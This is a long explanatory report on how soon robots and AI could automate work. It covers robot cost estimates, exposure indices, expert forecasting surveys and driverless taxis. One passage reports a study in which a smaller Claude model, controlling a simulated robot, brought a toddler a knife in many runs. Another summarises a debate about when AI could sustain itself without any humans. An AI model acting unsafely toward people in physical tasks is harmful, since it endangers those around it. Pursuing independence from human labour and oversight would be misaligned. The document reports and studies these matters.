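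About two-thirds of the 34% is work that robots can do only in spaces built for them, according to *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026), an investor's analysis of the robot business. Robots could do the rest, roughly 11% of working time, in a warehouse or on a street.

Software and robots mostly cover different work. Adding the tasks exposed to language models brings the total to about 80% of working time. Much of the rest is highly interpersonal, and some needs physical skills that no robot yet has.

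### What a robot's work costs

Anthropic then estimated the cost of using robots to produce what a worker produces in a year, including buying and installing the machines, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Robots were cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, weighted by time. Packing was among the few kinds of work where robots could compete on cost, and they can do 97% of a packer's tasks.

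Welding by robot was about five times as expensive as welding by hand. Robots can weld, but a welder also positions heavy parts, climbs ladders to awkward joints and inspects the result, and a robot needs further equipment for each of these tasks. Jobs in the house-building trades also combine one central skill with carrying, climbing and checking.

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If that continues, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to reach 10% in about 40 years. This is consistent with Palihapitiya's report that costs would have to fall by about 70% for the share to reach 10%, since 40 years of 3% reductions would leave costs at about 30% of their starting level (0.97⁴⁰). Choi reports that a 20% fall in costs would raise the share to 0.8%.

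| Fall in robots' cost | Share of working time where robots compete | Time needed at 3% a year | Time needed at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | | |
| 20% | 0.8% | About 7 years | Under 2 years |
| 70% | 10% | About 40 years | About 9 years |

The last column shows a rate four times as fast. In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times faster than in the past and the share reaches 10% around 2040. This takes longer than the nine years in the table, presumably because the faster rate does not start immediately.

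### Testing the estimates

Nakamura points out that Claude judged what each job involves, how long its tasks take, what robots can do and what they cost. Where there was no example of a robot doing a task, the ability was sometimes inferred from similar work. Using a model makes it practical to rate 19,000 tasks consistently. The close agreement between GPT-4 and human raters in 2023 is mildly reassuring, although people and models could share a mistaken idea of what robots can do.

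Written descriptions may also be a poor basis for judging physical work. A task like "install pipe supports" looks much simpler on paper than it is when the pipes are behind a wall. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put five Claude models through six everyday situations. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment tested how models behave rather than how tasks are rated.

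Errors in the cost estimates affect the exact figure of 0.3% more than the conclusion that robots are too expensive for nearly all work. If Claude overestimated every robot's cost by a quarter, true costs would be 20% lower and the share would more than double to 0.8%, but robots would still be too expensive for over 99% of work. The present share would reach 10% only if the estimates were more than three times too high.

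Published estimates of what a robot costs per hour range from $2 to more than $35. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary written with Navin Chaddha, attributes most of the difference to what each estimate includes. The $2 figure covers energy, software and routine maintenance, but not the machine itself. Estimates above $35 come from early installations, where robots stand idle for long periods and people supervise them.

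A robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours it works. Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, expects its next model to cost about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. That is $40 an hour if the robot works 2,000 hours a year, roughly one shift, and $20 an hour if it works 4,000. Agility puts the full cost of a worker at $30 an hour, so the robot becomes cheaper than a worker at about 2,700 hours a year.

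This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. Minevich also cites a JPMorgan estimate that two humanoid robots currently match the output of one worker. If that applied to Agility's robot, a pair would cost $160,000 a year and have to replace more than 5,300 hours of human work, or nearly 15 hours every day of the year.

Machines may be adopted in a different order from the one in which they become technically feasible, because some would be in use for more hours a day than others. A taxi can find passengers for much of the day and night, but restaurants are busiest for a few hours around mealtimes, and most building sites close in the evening. A robot cook or bricklayer with the same purchase price as a driverless taxi would therefore cost more per useful hour. Office software doesn't have this problem, because an office can choose to pay for computing only when it has forms to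 process.

### Whether the price trend will hold

The 40-year figure is a projection of an old trend, with wages and the content of jobs held fixed. If robots' costs fell by 3% a year while wages rose by 1% a year, both after inflation, the gap would close in about 30 years. Redesigning jobs to suit the robots could shorten the wait further.

Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Anthropic estimates that the amount of physical work beyond their reach has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that rate, the share of physical work that robots can do would rise from 74% to only about 79% in ten years.

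Some evidence suggests that AI could speed up both trends. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite tests in which Astra, an OpenAI model not designed for robots, handled objects better than the best models built for robots. The robot maker Figure says that adding videos of people to its training data raised the share of household tasks its robot finished in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. A robot that leaves 44% of its tasks unfinished would still need a person nearby.

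Setting up robots may also become much cheaper. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could not program a robot dog on its own and stalled at the first step, connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. Without human help, the newer model was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the people had completed. Ilie and colleagues add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

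Cheaper programming has a limited effect on the total cost of a robot because it does not make motors or hands cheaper. If programming accounted for a fifth of a robot's lifetime cost, making it free would cut the total by 20%, and by Anthropic's estimates robots would then compete for 0.8% of working time. A much bigger change would require robots that work faster, break less often and need no supervision. Palihapitiya notes that Anthropic's method would count these improvements as lower costs, since it measures cost per unit of work. The 40-year projection is a reasonable estimate of what happens if AI changes little in robotics, so it is probably too slow.

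### Observed exposure

All the measures described so far rely on judgements about what machines could do. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure called "observed exposure", which also uses records of what people use AI for. A task counts towards an occupation's score if a language model could in theory speed it up, according to Eloundou's ratings, and if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight when Claude automates it and half weight when Claude helps a person do it. The measure then weights tasks by working time, as usual.

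Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75% of their work. Customer service representatives were next, and data entry clerks were at 67%. Cooks, bartenders and dishwashers were among the 30% of workers with no coverage.

Actual use was far below the theoretical figures. In computing and mathematics, Claude covered 33% of tasks, compared with the 94% that language models could in theory speed up. Eloundou and colleagues gave the full score of 1 to approving repeat prescriptions for pharmacies, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all prevent a model from being used for a task it could feasibly do.

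The 2023 ratings were nevertheless a good guide to where people would use AI. About 97% of the Claude use that Anthropic matched to O*NET tasks was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 0.5 or 1. However, it was easy to predict that people would use a chatbot for writing and programming.

Observed exposure covers only the use of Claude, so an insurer that processes claims with another company's model adds nothing to the score. It also leaves out robots. Cooks score zero because they rarely use Claude at work, and their score would stay at zero even if every restaurant bought a frying robot. The measure is most useful for following adoption in office work, where it can track how much of the feasible work people have begun to hand over to AI.

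### The order each index implies

Most indices rank office work first among the four applications. The table uses the occupations nearest to each application, so its entries are approximate. It also includes an index of routine work, which Daron Acemoglu and David Autor adapted to O*NET in 2011, for comparison with the AI indices.

| Index | Most exposed of the four | Least exposed of the four |
|---|---|---|
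| Routine work (2011) | Administrative work | Driving |
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Administrative work and restaurants, about level | House building, though the trades vary widely |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | Administrative work | House building |
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | Administrative work, especially in finance | House building |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | Administrative work | The other three, level at zero for physical tasks |
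| Observed exposure (March 2026) | Administrative work | Restaurants, with cooks at zero |
| Robot study (September 2026) | Driving | Administrative work, since little of it is physical |

Among the exceptions, Webb's patent index comes closest to the popular sequence. It scores office work lower than most other work, but it also ranks food preparation workers among the least exposed of all occupations. Office work probably scores low because the patents are old, and few of them involved software that could read and write freely.

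The robot study supports putting driving before the other physical work. An Anthropic representative told Choi that physical automation would probably appear first in transport and logistics, where robots are already in use. But a robot index can't show whether driving will be automated before office work, which a different technology would do. Comparing the two requires an index that covers both technologies and estimates their costs in the same way. Anthropic's combined figure of 80% covers both, but it measures only feasibility.

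### Whether exposure has predicted changes in employment

An index could rank tasks correctly and still be a poor guide to what happens to jobs. In a similar exercise, economists classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad, but companies often kept the work in the US even though they could have moved it. Anthropic notes that a decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

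Automation indices have a mixed record. Workers later reported more automation in occupations that Frey and Osborne had scored higher, according to Epoch AI. But the scores added no predictive power once researchers accounted for basic facts about the job, such as whether a machine sets the pace of work. Across the economy, higher scores on broad automation indices have gone with weaker hiring, while higher scores on AI-only indices generally have not.

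Individual companies provide better evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2020 that firms whose work was more exposed to AI advertised more jobs for AI specialists and fewer of the exposed jobs. This held when they measured exposure with Webb's or Felten's index, and less firmly with Brynjolfsson's. The indices have so little in common that it is odd they all predict the same change. Each may identify a different group of exposed jobs, or firms that hire AI specialists may be reorganising in ways that reduce other hiring too.

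Anthropic's robot study looked back over 50 years, the longest record available for any of the indices, and found that wages and employment fell more in the jobs most exposed to robots. But those jobs also faced competition from imports and other machinery. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether factory robots reduced employment.

There has been less time to test measures of exposure to language models. Apollo (2026), an asset manager's paper on AI and the US labour market, cites a national survey in which existing exposure measures explained only about half of the differences in AI use between workers. Much of the rest depended on the individual, so two clerks with the same tasks may use AI to very different degrees.

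Anthropic also compared observed exposure with forecasts by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's forecast of an occupation's employment growth between 2024 and 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional exposure. Eloundou's ratings alone showed no such relationship. Agreement with a forecast is weaker evidence than agreement with actual outcomes, and the bureau's past projections have been little more accurate than extending existing trends.

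## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Exposure indices don't give dates, so to find out when machines might do a kind of work, researchers have mostly asked experts to guess. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that Donald Michie polled attendees of a lecture series at University College London in 1972, and most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Those 50 years ended in 2022, and many forecasts made from 2016 onwards have also reached their target dates or come true early.

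### Surveys of researchers

The most widely quoted dates come from a survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran in the early summer of 2016 and described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. For each milestone, some respondents gave the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date for each milestone is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

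Among occupations, respondents expected AI to be capable of lorry driving first, in 2027, then retail sales in 2031 and surgery in 2053. Among tasks, they expected it to translate as well as an amateur by 2024, write a good school essay by 2026 and write a bestseller by 2049. The forecasts of respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America differed by less than half a year for lorry driving, but by ten years for retail sales and by 44 years for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

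In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and readers of the news site The Conversation which of the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand were at risk of automation within two decades (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). On average the roboticists chose 29, the AI researchers 31 and the readers between 36 and 37. The readers also expected machines to match people in most professions by 2039, over 20 years earlier than the experts expected. Walsh concluded that the public should expect slower progress. The readers' date looks less naive now, because later groups of experts have given dates closer to it.

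In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences what share of all paid tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten, though individual answers ranged from almost none of the tasks to almost all of them. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the rest and were more certain of them, possibly because such a conference attracts people who expect faster progress.

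For *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (2019), Duckworth, Graham and Osborne asked 156 experts to rate whether existing technology could do particular tasks, rather than to predict future automation. They used a statistical model to extend the 4,599 ratings to about 2,000 work activities. Office, administrative and sales jobs came out as highly automatable, and jobs in education, law, the arts and the media as the least automatable.

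Grace and colleagues ran their later survey in the autumn of 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date for full automation of all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts for particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys they moved later.

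The most recent large survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

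The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters said 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century. If the experts' 20% chance that it does not is included, their answers imply even odds by about 2057.

| Respondents | Year asked | What machines could do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
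| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
| AI researchers | 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| Roboticists | 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2065 |
| Readers of a news site | 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2039 |
| People at AI conferences | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
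| People at AI conferences | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Expert panel | 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | About 2057 |

### How the wording changes the date

Asking about occupations instead of tasks added 77 years to the forecast in 2016 and 69 years in 2023. Occupations are made up of tasks, so each year's two forecasts should be close together, and at least one of them must be wrong by decades.

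Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to do the same for four particular jobs and then name one they thought would be among the last. Grace and colleagues suggest that working through examples could have changed people's expectations. Someone who has just thought of a very difficult job may well give a later date for all jobs.

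Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. Those who were asked to name a probability for a given year put the even chance 34 years ahead. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the forecast of 2047. The first form alone would have given about 2040, and the second about 2057.

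Respondents may also pay little attention to definitions. Walsh's AI researchers were asked about machines as good as a typical person in most professions, a much lower bar than beating everyone at everything, yet they gave the same year as the 2016 survey. Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting at METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight panellists raised a hand, but Cotra did not. She thinks people have watered down the term as it has become popular.

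The order of tasks within one survey should be more reliable than the dates, since the same wording affects all of them. But the surveys applied a cost test to occupations and not to tasks, so even one survey's dates don't show that AI will write essays (a task) a year before it drives lorries (an occupation).

### Forecasts that can now be scored

The table compares forecasts from the 2016 and 2023 surveys with the situation in December 2026. Some verdicts are matters of judgement, and others are nearly impossible to give. For example, respondents expected that by 2024 AI could handle telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans".

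| Milestone | Year asked | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Missed its date |
| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2016 | 2024 | Missed its date |
| Write simple programs in the language Python | 2016 | 2024 | Met about three years early |
| Translate as well as an amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Met, roughly on time |
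| Write a good school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Met about 25 years early |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016 | 2059 | Largely met, over 30 years early |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Met about 24 years early |
| Do a lorry driver's whole job | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
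| Do a retail salesperson's whole job | 2016 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Do a surgeon's whole job | 2016 | 2053 | Not yet due |

If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, about half of all events should happen after the dates to which they gave even odds, so a forecast of even odds by 2022 isn't wrong just because the event came later. But here both of the late events involve physical tasks and all of the early ones involve mental tasks, which is hard to explain by chance.

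The laundry forecast missed by a wide margin. In 2022, the year it fell due, the paper "SpeedFolding" reported that a two-armed robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour. That was several times faster than earlier robots, but a shop worker can fold a shirt in well under a minute.

### The early arrival of programming and mathematics

Respondents in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry and build Lego sets before AI could write a school essay. Respondents in 2023 expected robots to be able to wire a new house by 2040, and AI to be able to prove publishable theorems by 2045 and solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2050. The actual order has been the reverse. In November 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition,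 in which the best student scored 90. A year later, a proof found with AI settled one of the Millennium problems.

In October 2026, OpenAI also published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, all from one unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The table lists the 2016 milestone as only "largely met" because it also required AI to come up with the theorems, whereas people had chosen the problems for OpenAI's model.

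Specialists in forecasting did no better than the AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first results. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025, when it did so. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends. They also expected too much of some physical technologies. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among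 experts.

Forecasters were also slow to catch up. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, reports that its experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping to solve one, by 2040, but this happened about a year later.

Forecasts about programming have gone out of date almost as quickly. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were between three and three and a half hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By November, METR's figures implied very roughly five hours. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If task lengths keep growing at their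 recent pace, AI will reach eight hours early in 2027.

One explanation is that respondents ranked tasks by how hard people find them, and so expected AI to fold shirts before it did well on the Putnam mathematics competition. That reasoning overlooks Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. The rules that predict earlier automation for work with plentiful data and easily checked results would have done better.

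Experts may also overrate the difficulty of work that resembles their own. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 mentions. Science came next with 77, then healthcare with 56. Construction was not in the top five. The respondents had just estimated when AI research would be automated, which may have put such jobs in their minds.

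Duckworth's experts came closer to the right order. They were asked about the present, one task at a time, and they put office work ahead of factory work and transport. Duckworth and colleagues contrast this with the popular emphasis on physical jobs. But the experts too thought work in the arts and media was safe, a few years before AI began producing articles and illustrations on request.

### Household robots since 1983

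Predictions about housework have a longer record of disappointment. At the end of 1983, the Toronto Star asked the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov to describe the world of 2019. Asimov thought that robots, already spreading through industry, would enter the home within a generation. They did in a narrow sense, as the American company iRobot began selling its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and millions of homes now have a robot vacuum. But a Roomba only vacuums floors, and someone has to clear them first.

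In *A Robot in Every Home*, published in the January 2007 issue of Scientific American, Bill Gates compared robotics to the personal computer business of the 1970s. He mentioned a South Korean ministry that hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013. Neither that goal nor the 2022 forecast for laundry was met on time. Figure's robot finishes just over half of its household tasks in unfamiliar homes, which is a real advance, but it is still a long way from doing the housework unsupervised.

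On the prediction site Metaculus, 112 forecasters together give a 74% chance that, by the end of 2029, some company will be selling a general-purpose robot that learns new jobs from videos and costs less than $20,000. Many robots already cost less than that, so the price condition is easier to meet than the learning condition. A robot could meet both and still be too slow or unreliable for most buyers.

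The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, thinks people wrongly assume that a machine will be widely used once it works. He says getting it to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers, because it requires supply chains and customer support. He applies this to driverless taxis too, which companies have a poor record of delivering as promised.

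### Scenarios that put events in order

A few forecasters have written year-by-year stories, which have to put events in order, instead of answering survey questions. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, from August 2021. It predicted that companies would turn large language models into chatbots in 2022, that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Meta released its Diplomacy program Cicero the same month, three years earlier than predicted, and it ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league. The predicted order was largely correct, and most of the wrong dates were too late.

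Kokotajlo's essay inspired Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022), which also covers physical work. In this scenario, AI transforms digital work before 2030. It writes more than 90% of all code, and assistants that handle simple office chores become as common as Google. Lorries drive themselves on motorways but cannot manage the first and last miles. Robots work well in simulation but badly almost everywhere else. They become dependable only in the 2030s, and then quickly replace plumbers, mechanics and other manual workers. Slow-moving government bureaucracies change little between 2022 and 2030, even though AI takes over many clerical tasks.

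In early April 2023, less than four months after publishing the essay, Hobbhahn added a note saying that its timelines were too long and that many of the events it placed in the 2030s would probably happen before 2030. So far that looks right for software. Infobae, citing the company's own filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026), although one AI laboratory is hardly typical of all programming. For plumbers and mechanics, the original dates still look more likely to be right than the revised ones. The essay's original order, with digital work first, driving partly automated and manual trades last, has not needed correction yet.

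*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast of AGI later, during 2025, and then earlier again, in 2026. Eli Lifland, who worked with him on the later scenario *AI 2027*, did the same. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines. Part of its model forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Defining the term by a company's choice avoids some of the trouble with words like "human-level". This forecast covers only programming and gives no date for any physical work.

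### When AI could do without human labour

A debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, centres on how long physical work will lag behind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. They would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair the robots that worked in them. This would be far more demanding than automating the four applications, and would require most of the same physical skills.

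Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor software, as it was for driverless cars. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which lack a person's sense of touch and fine control. He adds that a human body can work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor will never pay for itself.

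If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have built about 20 million after ten years and about 100 million after 12 or 13. So if today's bodies are good enough and only the software is missing, factories could within Cotra's ten years build the millions of robots she thinks an AI population would need. If engineers still have to invent a body that is cheap, durable and dexterous, output of adequate robots hasn't started doubling yet. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, which is not far from what the arithmetic gives, so much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about when that doubling starts.

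Lee's other evidence is the history of simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where Starship's robots, essentially boxes on wheels, were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects repairs and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

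They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on that knowledge before then, since chip production is a bottleneck for them, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is strongest for chip factories, which are more profitable than many of the trades that supply them. For those trades, her argument depends on general-purpose robots, which she expects to learn many physical jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays and code.

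They agree about part of the order, despite the gap between their dates. Lee accepts that AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions, and direct people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could cost-effectively do everything those people do. On that view, management would be automated well before manual labour, the reverse of the commonly expected order.

Lee expects most physical work to go to specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest, such as unloading a self-driving lorry. He would therefore treat a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were still clumsy. Cotra would push back her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She would also like regular counts of the people still needed in the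 chip factories, mines and power stations behind AI, and guesses that the number is in the tens of millions.

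## Driving

Driving comes first in the popular sequence partly because it looks simple. It is a single continuous skill that one person performs sitting down, with a steering wheel and a couple of pedals, and a published code sets out who gives way to whom. Automating it would also be valuable. Taxi and haulage firms spend heavily on drivers' wages, and 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

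Others thought automated driving was out of reach because nobody could write down rules for some manoeuvres. Levy and Murnane's book *The New Division of Labor* (2004) gives the example of a lorry driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to pick out the relevant vehicles from a mass of sights and sounds, estimate their speed and guess whether one is about to slow down. There may also be a child at the kerb, or a police officer waving people through against the lights. Engineers got round the lack of written rules by training software on examples, and junctions are now among the places where driverless taxis do best compared with human drivers.

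### How a driverless car works

Many times a second, a driverless car senses its surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and steers, accelerates or brakes to follow it.

Most driverless taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla's cars rely on cameras. Software combines the readings into a model of the scene that includes the position, size and speed of each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Many systems also match the readings to a detailed stored map to determine which lane the car is in and where to expect a traffic light.

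Predicting what other road users will do is harder because their intentions aren't visible. For each road user, the software produces several possible paths and assigns each a probability. An oncoming car, for example, will most likely go straight on, but it might turn or speed up to get through before the lights change.

The planner then looks for a path that stays clear of the paths other road users are likely to take. Suppose the left turn takes five seconds and the nearest oncoming car is travelling at 40 mph, or about 18 metres a second. That car will cover 90 metres during the turn. To leave two seconds to spare, the planner should start the turn only when the other car is at least 125 metres away. A longer margin makes the turn safer, but on a busy road a car with a very long margin might never turn.

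In the early prototypes, engineers wrote most of this software by hand. Neural networks, which learn from examples, replaced hand-written code first for recognizing objects, then for prediction, and later for much of the planning. In 2024 Tesla released a version that replaced most of its hand-written code for city streets with a network trained on recordings of human drivers. Such a network can pick up habits that nobody thought to write down, like edging forward at a junction to show that you mean to go. But when it makes a mistake, engineers cannot find a faulty line of code and correct it. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also uses large trained models, and separate software checks each planned path before the car follows it.

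### Levels of automation and remote assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road and stays responsible |
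| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the vehicle asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software in Tesla's private cars is at level 2. Driverless taxis are at level 4 and drive only in conditions their operators choose, such as a particular part of a city in reasonable weather. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from widening those conditions. No company has reached level 5.

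Level 4 cars still get help from people. In remote assistance, a car that cannot interpret a situation contacts a person in an office, who looks through its cameras and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person operates the steering and brakes from a distance.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed figures that Waymo files with California's regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars in the state stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, which is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. Across the fleet of more than 2,000 cars, that is 73 stops an hour. If each stop took one person three minutes, about four people would be busy at any moment on average, though Waymo would need more on duty to cover the peaks. Remote help therefore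 takes far less labour than a driver in every car. But the number of stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the workload is growing with the fleet.

### Promises and setbacks

In March 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course the following year. In 2007 six completed an urban course with junctions and moving traffic at a closed air base. Google hired engineers from the leading teams and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

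Companies then started to announce dates for driverless cars. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road in 2020. General Motors planned to open a driverless taxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day in 2020. All of these plans failed. Demonstrations on chosen routes had shown that the cars could handle ordinary traffic, but a public service also has to handle events that happen once in 100,000 miles.

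Two crashes then led companies to end their driverless car programmes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the person supervising it was not watching the road, and Uber gave up developing its own driverless cars in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. California's regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

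Waymo expanded more slowly. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### Driverless vehicles in late 2026

| Operator | Vehicles | Where | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 3,600 in September 2026 | 13 US metropolitan areas | 357,000 rides a week in California alone |
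| Tesla | More than 1,300 in December 2026 | Mostly Texas and Florida | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week up to mid-October |
| Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai | About 3,000 together, earlier in 2026 | Cities across China, and some abroad | About 250,000 driverless rides a week at Baidu in October 2025 |

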